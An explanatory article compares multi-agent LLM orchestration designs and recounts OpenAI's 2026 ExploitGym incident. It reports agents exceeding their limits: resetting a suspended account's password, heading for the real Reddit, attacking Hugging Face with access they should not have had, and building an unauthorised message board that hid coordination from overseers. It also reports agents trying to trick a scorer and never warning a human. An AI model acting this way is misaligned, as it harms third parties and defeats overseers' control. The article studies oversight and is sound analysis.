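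The run ends when the Orchestrator judges the task complete or when the program reaches a limit on time or attempts. The Orchestrator then reviews the full transcript and gives a final answer or, if it can't, its best guess.

To measure what the ledgers contribute, the researchers replaced the Orchestrator with AutoGen's plain group chat mechanism, which only chose the next speaker. Performance fell by 31% on the validation questions of GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web searches, files and code. This must be a relative drop, because the full system, running on GPT-4o, solved only about 32% of GAIA's test questions. The replacement removed the plan, the loop detection and the instructions to individual agents together, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

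Magentic-One still had the problems its ledgers were meant to catch. GPT-4o labeled the errors in the system's logs, so the labels are approximate. The most common problem was agents repeating actions that had already failed, such as the same web search. The second most common was marking a task as complete without properly verifying the result. Magentic-One has no separate reviewer, so the model that plans and directs the work also decides when it is finished.

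### Actions that nobody requested

During development and testing, Magentic-One's agents tried several things that nobody had asked for. In their section on risks, Fourney and colleagues report the following:

- A configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then they tried to reset its password.
- The test tasks used the name "Reddit" for a forum that only contained data from Reddit. Some agents recognised that it wasn't Reddit and set out for the real site, until network restrictions blocked them.
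- Agents accepted cookie agreements and websites' terms and conditions without involving a person. They did correctly refuse captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out.
- In a handful of cases, agents tried to recruit people to help. They attempted to post on social media and to email the authors of textbooks, and one drafted a freedom of information request to a government body.

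The attempts to recruit people failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them. The agents kept trying until the researchers changed the prompts.

The paper doesn't report how often these actions occurred or compare them with actions under a fixed pattern, so it is unclear how much the flexible design contributed. Replanning is a plausible cause, because after a stall the Orchestrator has to find a different approach, such as writing to a textbook's author instead of searching the web again. But a browsing agent in a fixed sequence could also reset a password during its own step, since the fixed order only determines when it acts.

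The Orchestrator's close control may make such behaviour easier to spot. WebSurfer carries out one action per instruction, so resetting a password would normally take several instructions, all of which would appear in the logs. An overseer might see much less in a fixed pattern that gives a web agent a whole subtask and records only the result.

Two of these episodes began with human mistakes, one a faulty configuration and the other a misleading name. Expired passwords and badly labelled systems are common in workplaces, so agents there would run into similar obstacles, probably with more access than they had in the laboratory. Fourney and colleagues conclude that agents should have only the access they need and as much human oversight as possible, and that systems should pause for human input before taking actions that are hard or impossible to undo. The experiments used GPT-4o and o1-preview,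 both from 2024, and newer models may behave better or worse.

### Magentic-One in Agent Framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework offers the design as its "magentic" pattern. The manager uses the prompts from the original paper by default. The developer can have a person review the plan before work begins.

Microsoft describes the pattern as a group chat with a very powerful manager, and recommends a plain group chat for work that doesn't need complex planning. The main difference from the original is that developers can replace the four specialised agents with any others. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation still called the pattern's performance outside the original design "untested". A month later, Microsoft declared the pattern stable, which presumably refers to the software, not the quality of the results. A company that builds a team with a tax agent and a contracts agent, for example,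 should run its own tests rather than rely on the 2024 results.

### What designers get in return

Designers accept a less predictable route because it can change with what the agents discover. Fourney and colleagues saw this when they removed agents from the team to measure how much each one contributed. In one case, without an agent that could write or run code, FileSurfer read a program and predicted its output. In another, without FileSurfer, the remaining agents looked for an online viewer to open a PDF. A fixed sequence would probably have failed at the missing step.

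Both improvisations also carry risks. Predicting a program's output is less reliable than running it, and uploading a confidential PDF to an online viewer would leak it. A team that improvises around harmless obstacles can also get around restrictions that somebody put there on purpose.

Some tasks in the demonstrations don't need this flexibility. To answer the basketball question in Microsoft's guide, the team has to find the top scorer, look up his rebounds for each of two seasons and calculate the change. The planner writes down these four steps at the start and the team follows them in order, so a programmer could have written the same sequence in advance.

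Microsoft recommends the magentic pattern for a task "you would not trust to a hand-wired pipeline". That makes sense for open-ended research, but is less convincing if you distrust the pipeline because a mistake would have serious consequences. In that case, it may be better to narrow the task until a fixed pattern can handle it.

The evidence that planning helps most on hard tasks is mixed. Fourney and colleagues write that Magentic-One seems to compete better on hard tasks than on easy ones, perhaps because its overhead is worthwhile only in long jobs. On AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web questions, the GPT-4o version did score 16.9% on the hardest category, against 13.3% for the best comparable rival. But on GAIA, the version that also used o1-preview narrowly beat the best rival at the easiest level, 54.8% to 53.8%, and lost at the hardest, 22.9% to 26.5%. The rivals were not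 chosen to represent fixed patterns, so these figures are of little use for comparing fixed and flexible designs.

Magentic-One was also slow and expensive. Most problems took dozens of rounds and model calls, so a task could take tens of minutes and cost several dollars at 2024 prices. Fourney and colleagues leave open which kind of control suits which tasks. They suggest alternatives, including one stricter than their own design, in which the orchestrator would write its plan as a program and then follow it exactly.

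## Patterns generated for each task

A group chat manager chooses who speaks next based on the messages so far. In other systems, an algorithm designs the interaction pattern, usually after training on sample tasks with known answers. GPTSwarm and AFlow (both 2024) search for one good graph and reuse it for every later task. Newer generators such as TopoDIM generate a new graph for each query before any agent starts work. In Puppeteer (2025), a trained orchestrator picks the agents one step at a time, with no graph set in advance.

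### Searching for one graph

Six agents have 30 possible one-way connections between them. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2³⁰ topologies, more than a billion, which is too many to test them all. GPTSwarm instead gives each connection a probability. It samples a few graphs, runs the task on each, and raises the probabilities of the connections in graphs that scored well. The goal is to find the probabilities that maximise E[u(G)], the expected score u of a sampled graph G. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) sets out the mathematics of this kind of search. GPTSwarm also improves the agents' prompts, according to *AQA* (2024).

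*AFlow* (2024) searches over program code. It starts from a template workflow, and a language model edits the prompts or the connections. AFlow runs each new version on sample tasks and stores the scores in a tree, so that later edits build on the changes that helped. The result is one script. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that a search of up to 20 rounds cost about $44 and produced a short Python program. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) points out that workflows written as code are explicit and can be checked automatically. *FlowScout* (2026) uses records of past tasks to guide a similar search over workflows of model calls and tool calls.

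It is less clear that the graphs work well. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) found that GPTSwarm was better at removing connections from a fully connected graph than at improving the answers. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPTSwarm and four methods that prune agents or connections, each against random pruning to the same size. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.77 points with the learned graphs and 0.44 with the random ones.

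Much of that result comes from one case, in which GPTSwarm pruned a chain of six agents solving school maths problems. It cut a few connections that the work had to pass through, and accuracy fell from about 94% to under 8%. The other four methods beat random pruning by about 0.75 points, which is within the variation the researchers measured between repeated runs on one of the tests. The researchers used small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

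### How AdaptOrch chooses a pattern

*AdaptOrch* (Yu, 2026) describes a system that uses a short rule to pick one of four standard patterns for each task. A language model first splits the task into subtasks. For each subtask, it lists which others must finish first and labels how much context the subtask needs to share with each of them. The program then converts these labels into numbers called coupling strengths: 0 for none, 0.3 for weak, 0.7 for strong and 1 for critical.

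This gives a graph with a set V of subtasks and a set E of dependencies. It must contain no loops, since otherwise a subtask could end up waiting for itself. AdaptOrch then measures the graph:

- The width, ω, is the size of the largest group of subtasks in which none depends on another, even indirectly. All of them could run at once.
- The parallelism ratio is r = ω/|V|, where |V| is the number of subtasks.
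- The coupling density, γ, is the average coupling strength, or the sum of all the strengths divided by |E|, the number of dependencies.

The program goes through the following rule in order and stops at the first line that applies:

1. If there are no dependencies, use the parallel pattern.
2. If ω = 1, use the sequential pattern.
3. If γ > 0.6 and |V| > 5, use the hierarchical pattern.
4. If r > 0.5 and γ ≤ 0.6, use the parallel pattern.
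5. Otherwise, use the hybrid pattern.

The parallel and sequential patterns work like their fixed counterparts, and the hierarchical pattern has a lead agent, much like Magentic-One's Orchestrator. The hybrid pattern sorts the subtasks into layers, runs the subtasks within each layer in parallel, and passes the results to the next layer.

AdaptOrch also computes the graph's depth, which is the total weight of the heaviest path through it, but the printed rule doesn't use this depth.

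### A worked example

Suppose a town asks whether it should replace its street lamps. The model splits the request into four subtasks: find the price of new lamps (A), find the current electricity use (B), look up the rules on light pollution (C), and write a recommendation (D). D depends on the other three. The model labels the links from A and B as strong and the link from C as weak.

A, B and C don't depend on each other, so ω = 3 and r = 3/4 = 0.75. The coupling density is γ = (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.57. The fourth line of the rule is the first that applies, so AdaptOrch chooses the parallel pattern. The agent that writes the recommendation starts at the same time as the three researchers, without the price, the electricity use or the rules.

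If the model had labelled the link from C as strong, γ would be 0.7 and the rule would choose the hybrid pattern, so the choice depends on one word from a language model. The three researchers would then finish first and pass their results to the writer, which is the right order. With two more research subtasks, also strongly linked to the recommendation, the graph would have six subtasks and the rule would put a lead agent in charge.

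A later stage might repair the mistake. After a parallel run, AdaptOrch calculates how similar the outputs are in meaning. If the similarity is high enough, an agent merges them. If it is too low, another agent tries to resolve the conflicts, and if the result still scores badly, the program adds 0.2 to γ and applies the rule again. In the example, that would raise γ to 0.77 and switch the pattern to hybrid. But this repair would be partly luck, since findings about prices and light pollution may score low just because they cover different subjects. Yu acknowledges that the score doesn't measure logical consistency.

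Yu argues that there can be at most five retries, because rising coupling eventually forces the hierarchical pattern. But the printed rule allows that pattern only for tasks with more than five subtasks, so the street-lamp task would go to the hybrid pattern on every retry, and the rule doesn't guarantee that the retries would end. Yu reports that 94% of tasks needed no more than two rounds, but anyone who builds this should still set a firm limit on retries.

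### How much the choice of pattern helps

Yu tested AdaptOrch on bug fixes in real software (SWE-bench Verified), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and questions that need facts from several documents (HotpotQA). The scores are percentages:

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 42.8 | 46.2 | 68.3 |
| Always parallel | 47.3 | 44.1 | 72.8 |
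| Always sequential | 45.6 | 50.3 | 69.1 |
| One model sampled repeatedly, same token budget | 51.5 | 52.3 | 75.5 |
| AdaptOrch | 52.6 | 53.1 | 76.4 |

The wrong pattern can hurt performance. On the science questions, running everything in parallel did worse than using one model alone. The paper's summary gives a 12–23% improvement over fixed patterns, but those figures match the gain over the best single model. The gain over the better of the two fixed patterns in the table was 5–11%.

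AdaptOrch also used more than three times as many tokens as the single model, and most of its advantage seems to come from the extra tokens. Asking one model repeatedly, with the same token budget as AdaptOrch, scored within about one point of it on every test. The paper is also inconsistent about how often the rule chooses the hybrid pattern, giving about half the time in one table and about 15% in another. The results are therefore fairly weak evidence that choosing a pattern for each task is worthwhile.

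### Graphs drawn for each query

AdaptOrch has only four patterns to choose from. *TopoDIM* (2026), published in January, describes a trained generator that goes through the agents pair by pair and chooses one of four options for each:

- a conditioned connection, where the second agent works from the first one's output;
- a feedback connection, where the second agent criticises the first one's output and the first tries again;
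- a debate connection, where the second agent challenges the first for two rounds and then answers;
- no connection.

Five agents form ten pairs, and each pair has four options, so there are 4¹⁰ possible graphs (about a million). For each pair, the generator sets the probability of each option based on the two agents' roles and the query, then picks one at random using those probabilities. It blocks conditioned and debate connections that would create a loop, keeps only the connections it is most confident in, and drops any agent left with none. The agents then run through the graph once, without the repeated rounds of discussion that make many older systems use a lot of compute.

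Training takes 40 to 80 sample queries. Each generated graph receives a reward R = λR_task + (1 − λ)R_div, where λ sets the balance between the two terms. R_task is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. R_div is higher when the graph contains a more even mix of connection types, which keeps the generator from settling on one type.

The headline result is a 46% reduction in tokens compared with the rival that used the fewest, with slightly better accuracy. That figure comes from one of two tests, and the reduction on the other was 34%. Accuracy on the first test was about one percentage point higher, which amounts to one or two more correct answers out of 153 questions.

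A successor, *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), also considers how good the underlying model is. It gives each model 48 probe questions once and uses the results to estimate how well the model would handle a new query alone. If the model would probably succeed, the system activates fewer roles and connections. With stronger models, it raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 90.0% and used 36% fewer tokens. Skipping roles could be a problem if one of them is a safety reviewer, because an easy request can still be harmful.

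Generating a new graph for each query may not be necessary. Two of the pruning methods that Zhang and colleagues tested can adapt the graph to each query, but using a single fixed graph instead did not change accuracy or cost. TopoDIM builds its graphs from scratch, which neither method does, so this result may not apply to it.

### An orchestrator trained step by step

*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Puppeteer, an orchestrator trained to choose agents during the run. At each step, it reads the task and all output so far and gives each agent a probability of going next, and the chosen agent then adds its output. The run ends when it reaches a limit or when the orchestrator selects a "terminator" agent. Only the orchestrator learns, unlike in systems that train agents to message each other.

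The reward at the last step T is r − λC_T, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a quality score between 0 and 1 for open-ended tasks. C_T is the cost of that step, weighted by λ, which is set to 0.1. The costs of earlier steps are also subtracted, and later steps cost more, so the orchestrator learns to finish quickly. After each batch of runs, training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

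With large models, the average score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 during training, while token use generally fell. With small models, it rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and scores on two of the four tests fell. The patterns in early runs contained several separate chains of agents, but later patterns concentrated the work on a few "hub" agents and returned to them repeatedly.

Puppeteer and a group chat manager both pick agents as the work proceeds. A developer can change the manager's choices by rewording its prompt, but changing Puppeteer's choices takes more training. Because Puppeteer keeps learning from completed tasks, last month's traces may be a poor guide to this month's runs.

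*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists Puppeteer as the earliest system in its collection to train the orchestrator explicitly. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a later such system, CORL, that balances performance against a budget, and warns that a central orchestrator can become a single point of failure.

### What the designs reward

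| System | When the pattern is settled | What the design rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GPTSwarm | Before deployment | Task score |
| *AFlow* | Before deployment | Score on sample tasks |
| AdaptOrch, by Yu | Before each run, and again after a failed merge | Accuracy, used to set the coupling threshold |
| *TopoDIM* | Before each run | Correct answers and a mix of connection types |
| Successor by Wang and colleagues | Before each run | Correct answers and fewer connections |
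| Puppeteer, by Dang and colleagues | Step by step | Good answers and less computation |

None of these objectives includes safety or legibility, and none rewards speed directly, although Yu measures it. TopoDIM's ethics statement relies on the safeguards of the underlying models. The paper includes a test with a faulty agent, but that test isn't part of the training reward.

Because of this omission, an optimiser that counts only correctness and token use could remove a safety reviewer, which uses tokens on every task and may seldom change whether the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that a pruning method can reduce token use by disabling the agents that run code or look things up, which are often the ones that verify the work. Developers could prevent this fairly easily. TopoDIM already blocks connections that would form a loop, and the same mechanism could presumably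 require a connection to a reviewer.

*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closest to treating legibility as an objective. It presents an add-on that trims a generated graph before the run and works with different generators. A smaller graph is easier to read, but an overseer can't tell whether a run is safe just from knowing which messages matter for an answer.

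### Inspecting a graph or watching it form

A person can review AFlow's script once and then reuse it many times. One review isn't enough for TopoDIM, which may produce a different graph for each query, but a program can quickly check every graph. It could, for example, reject any graph with a path to the final answer that doesn't pass through a reviewer. For AdaptOrch, checking that no subtask starts before the ones it depends on would have caught the street-lamp mistake.

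Checking only the structure of a graph can miss problems. Zhang and colleagues built their test system to refuse invalid graphs, but the broken chain that lowered GPTSwarm's score by 86 points evidently passed because it was valid, though useless. In 13 of their 38 test set-ups, GPTSwarm also reassigned the agents' roles without changing the number of agents or connections. A reviewer who checked only the connections could miss that the coder and the code reviewer had swapped places.

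The program also has to enforce the approved graph. Zhang and colleagues built their system on AutoGen's graph feature and added a filter to every agent, because AutoGen might otherwise deliver messages along connections outside the graph. Some systems store only probabilities. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that draws the actual graph from learned scores, so an inspector needs to see the drawn graph as well as the scores. TopoDIM's final version gives each agent a small network that chooses that agent's connections, partly for privacy, so someone would have to collect those choices to inspect the whole graph.

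An overseer can't inspect Puppeteer's interaction pattern before a run because, as Dang and colleagues write, "the topology emerges incrementally during reasoning". They can reconstruct the graph only after the run. An overseer can watch each step and stop the run, but by then earlier agents may already have sent an email or deleted a file. A monitor can still enforce rules about past steps, such as "no email until a reviewer has approved it", but it can't confirm halfway through a run that a review will happen later.

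Other systems fall in between. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that a pruning method called AgentPrune can settle its graph after the early rounds of a query, so an inspector would have to pause the run at that point to check it. *HierFlow* (2026) searches for a small workflow for each subtask as the work proceeds, so each small workflow exists before it runs, but the full workflow does not exist before the work begins. For *Holos* (2026), Nie, Guo and colleagues built an interface that displays the task graph during execution, which makes the run easier to watch.

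A system is also easier to watch if its next step is partly predictable. *Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving* (2026) scored four versions of a six-agent system on how predictable the next agent was. A fixed pipeline scored 1, a group chat in which a model picked the speakers scored 0.57, and a random order scored 0.12. But the predictions had to come from records of earlier runs, which would become less useful if an orchestrator were trained further.

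### Predictability and adaptation

Yu is the most explicit about this trade-off. He says that MetaGen, a system whose roles and topologies evolve together, adapts impressively while "sacrificing the predictability that our closed-form routing algorithm provides". He also criticises DyTopo, which matches individual pairs of agents, because its topologies are harder to interpret. Yu's own system, AdaptOrch, is only partly predictable. A language model supplies the input to its routing rule, as with Conductor's branches, and in the hierarchical pattern a lead agent directs the work during the run.

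Dang and colleagues mostly discuss the problems with fixed topologies, which they argue are too rigid for varied tasks and large numbers of agents. They don't count the loss of predictability as a drawback of flexible ones. They limit the length of chains and the number of parallel paths, but present these limits as a way to avoid waste.

Yu's plans for AdaptOrch would also make it somewhat less predictable. He suggests replacing the published rule, which is five lines of arithmetic, with a trained classifier and letting the pattern change during a run. Either change might improve accuracy, but a classifier would be harder to check by hand, and the pattern in use at the end of a run might not be the one approved at the start.

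## Agents that organise themselves

A developer can also let the agents organise themselves, without a manager to assign work or an algorithm to generate a graph for each task. Each agent looks at the task, and perhaps at the others' work, and decides what to contribute. Researchers have tested this arrangement, and AI companies have started to train models for it. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI organised themselves although nobody had asked them to.

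### Four ways to divide the work

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) gave groups of agents the same tasks under four main protocols, which differ in how much they let the agents decide. A pilot used eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. A later test compared only the two best protocols, using 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model.

Another language model scored each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of these four scores divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

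| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | When the agents work | What each agent sees | Pilot | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | All at once, after the coordinator | The coordinator's assignment | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each agent for itself | One after another, in a fixed order | The finished work of every earlier agent | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Each agent for itself | All at once, in two rounds | The roles that the others say they intend to take | 0.510 | – |
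| Shared | Each agent for itself | All at once | A record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

Sequential won both tests, beating Coordinator by 13% in the pilot and by 14% in the later one. It beat Shared, the freest protocol, by 44%. Sequential is still a constrained pattern, despite the advice in the paper's title to drop hierarchy and roles. The developer fixes the order of turns and what each agent sees, and the agents choose only their roles and whether to take part.

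Suppose eight agents have to plan a hospital's move to a new records system. Under Shared, three of them might write about data security and none about staff training, because they can't see what the others are doing. Under Broadcast, those three would learn that they overlap, but they might then all switch to training. A coordinator avoids the duplication, but if it leaves out training, the agents working in parallel can't notice the gap. Under Sequential, the fifth agent reads four finished sections, sees that training is missing and writes about it.

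Sequential is slow, though. Sixteen agents need 16 turns, one after another, whereas Coordinator needs only two stages however large the group is.

### How far the results go

Sequential also outperformed Coordinator with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713). But Sequential differs from Coordinator in two ways, because its agents choose their own roles and also read the finished work of the agents before them. Dochkina attributes the advantage to the finished work, which is better information than a plan or a statement of intent. The paper doesn't compare Sequential with a sequence of agents in assigned roles, a comparison that would test whether choosing roles also helps.

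A smaller test compared free roles with fixed ones in groups of eight agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher with free roles (0.594, against 0.574 with fixed roles), while GLM-5 scored higher with fixed roles (0.574, against 0.519 with free roles). Dochkina concludes that self-organisation helps only models above a certain level of capability, and that weaker models do better with rigid structure.

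Results from two models are weak evidence for a threshold. Claude's gain of 0.020 is about a third of a point out of the 16 the judge can award, and the paper reports no significance test for it. GLM-5, which the paper places below the threshold, gained 12% from Sequential in the larger test, and the small model in the pilot also did best under Sequential. GLM-5 sat out only 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Claude, which conflicts with the paper's claim that weak models sit out too often.

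Dochkina also suggests that designed structures hold strong models back, because Claude scored 0.689 in groups with fixed roles and 0.875 under Sequential. But the score of DeepSeek, which she also counts as strong, fell from 0.978 to 0.829. The two set-ups had different group sizes, so neither change is good evidence about the effect of structure.

The paper is also a preprint by a single author, the tasks are synthetic, and no human graded the answers. The judge was GPT-4o in the first two series of experiments and GPT-5.4 in the third, so scores from different series aren't comparable. Dochkina acknowledges that judge models may prefer long answers, and agents that build on each other's work may well write longer ones. She plans to release the data and code once the paper is accepted. Until then, others will find it hard to check these points.

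The experiment is more convincing on the narrower claim that agents divide work better when they can see what the others have finished. It provides much less evidence about safety. Dochkina defines a measure of risk that counts errors and compliance failures, but reports no separate results for it. Under Sequential, an agent may decide to review the others' work, but none has to, and no agent checks the last agent's work. A developer could reserve the last place for a reviewer and keep the rest of the design.

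### Models trained to work together

Dochkina changed only the rules around existing models. AI companies can also change the models, by training them to cooperate.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy, is the most prominent advocate of letting agents organise themselves. He discussed multi-agent AI in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, which was billed as covering "The Bitter Lesson vs Agent Harnesses". The bitter lesson is computer scientist Rich Sutton's claim that general methods, which improve with more computing power, eventually beat methods built on human expertise. A harness is the code around a model, including any interaction pattern that a developer has written.

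According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Brown thought the field relied too much on strategies that needed detailed human guidance and wouldn't scale naturally. He gave no examples, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. A developer who splits a job between a planner, a writer and a reviewer is guessing how best to divide it. That division stays fixed as the models improve, so at some point they could find a better one themselves. If the models learn to cooperate during training, the way they divide the work can improve as they do.

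By September 2026, Brown was saying that OpenAI sometimes trained its models alongside other agents, gave them tools for messaging each other and encouraged them to reach goals together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Brown attributes the progress since then mostly to more general and powerful models, and hasn't said what else OpenAI changed.

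Dochkina's results support only half of Brown's argument. Agents that chose their own roles did better than agents with a coordinator, but only when someone else had fixed the order, and the protocol that gave agents the most freedom did worst. Models trained to cooperate might do better under that protocol, but she didn't test this.

Brown's argument is also about performance, but some hand-built structure, such as a rule that a reviewer must approve every outgoing email, exists for other reasons. A better model doesn't make such a rule obsolete, so developers who accept everything Brown says about scaling could still keep it.

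### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together for a few days and solved a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The run is a striking example of self-organised work, but Brown gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He had no evidence that the task needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried because such runs are expensive.

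Other results also point to diminishing returns. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the biggest improvement came with the increase from one agent to ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Dochkina found no gain in quality between 64 agents and 256, but she tested this on the easiest of her four levels of task, where the smaller groups already scored 0.96 and had little room to improve.

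Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how quickly the returns from adding agents diminish. He uses λ, a parameter from economics that measures how well people can work on a task in parallel. In the usual form of the model, n workers make progress n^λ times as fast as one. If λ = 1, ten workers are ten times as fast, and if λ is lower, they slow each other down. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to estimates for human teams. Ten times as many agents would work about three to five times as fast, and would use two to three times as much computing power for the same result.

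On this evidence, large groups mainly save time. But in a paper released on 17 September, researchers from Microsoft and Berkeley reported that teams of agents outscored single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. There was also one task that the single agent could not do. Understanding AI considers it an open question whether groups do more than save time, because the result covers only a few cases.

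### A message board that nobody designed

OpenAI wanted its agents to cooperate in the mathematics run, but two months earlier, in July 2026, it had tried to prevent cooperation. It was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% ran on Sol itself.

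The fullest account of how the agents coordinated is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had first disclosed the agents' message board three weeks earlier, at the Black Hat security conference.

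The board was possible because all the agents used the same internal service to install software. The service didn't keep their activity separate, so an agent could notice the others and leave text where they would find it. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Others soon came across it, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

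Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause, because an agent with several days to spend on a broken task had good reason to look for help. In its technical report, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

Training probably contributed too. OpenAI's models learn to share work through an official messaging tool, which lets a model start a few subagents and exchange information with them. OpenAI believes that some models generalised from this and, in rare cases, improvised other channels during training, even with the tool switched off. An agent might leave a reminder to itself in a shared place, where another agent would find it, infer that other agents were present and reply. Training then reinforced this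 behaviour. OpenAI estimates that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during one training run, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The July message board wasn't the first. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking others to upload it, and by the next day other agents were finding such notes. On 27 June, OpenAI staff investigating an alert linked it to an improvised message board and decided they didn't need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the software service, which erased the messages, but agents in the restarted test were messaging each other again within about 20 hours.

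### How the agents divided the work

The agents with impossible tasks wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They believed the scorer would read their traces and reject answers reached in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist, and each new agent picked up the mistaken belief from the board.

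About ten hours after the board appeared, a second agent with the same impossible task arrived. It had a much larger budget left, so the agent that had started the board sent over its notes and let the newcomer take over the research. The newcomer became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

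Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents that had almost used up their budgets and persuading them to run experiments that might help the group but could ruin the recruits' own tasks. In one message, a recruiter reminded a reluctant agent that it had little to lose and asked it to "please honor commit". The agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in.

The agents also made up rules as they went along:

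- A shared item could have an owner, and other agents could post HOLD, STOP or VETO to prevent a change to it. When one owner went silent, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over, and the owner later thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes on a riskier plan, then went ahead when nobody answered.
- One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, and nobody ever wrote to it. Another had the same idea about five hours later, when the main board had become too crowded, and this time the practice spread.
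- On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. One agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

The agents on the board had only a loose hierarchy. METR sorted the messages with a program and counted about 37,400 that shared information or ideas, 19,300 that asked for something and 3,800 that dealt with coordination. Most agents apparently took up whatever looked useful, and the main coordinator played only a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face.

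### Who joined and who refused

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% soon joined in. METR used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. Of these agents, 97 joined for information about the scorer and 89 for solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR didn't have time to check this classification carefully.

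Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One of these agents cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that refused altogether. According to METR's paraphrase, it reasoned that another agent was probably behind some malicious uploads to Hugging Face and that it should stay away. A second agent, citing the ethical risk, declined to take an action that could have disrupted Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using access it should never have had.

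In a third case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked for consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving something away), and the first agent complied. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected had also done much to start the attack on Hugging Face, so it objected to deceiving a person but apparently not to breaking into a company's systems.

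None of these agents warned a human. METR searched all its traces and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. A few reported problems to the message board instead. The refusal may have protected the agent that refused, but the others carried on and OpenAI learned nothing from it. These agents had no obvious way to reach a person, and might have behaved differently if they had.

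### The limits of the two reports

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR and the company had agreed on seven questions. Six were similar to questions METR had already published, and OpenAI requested the seventh. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine (26 June to 13 July) and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 traces, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and estimate that these cover slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

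Nobody could read that much in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. The message counts are probably more reliable than the judgments about motive.

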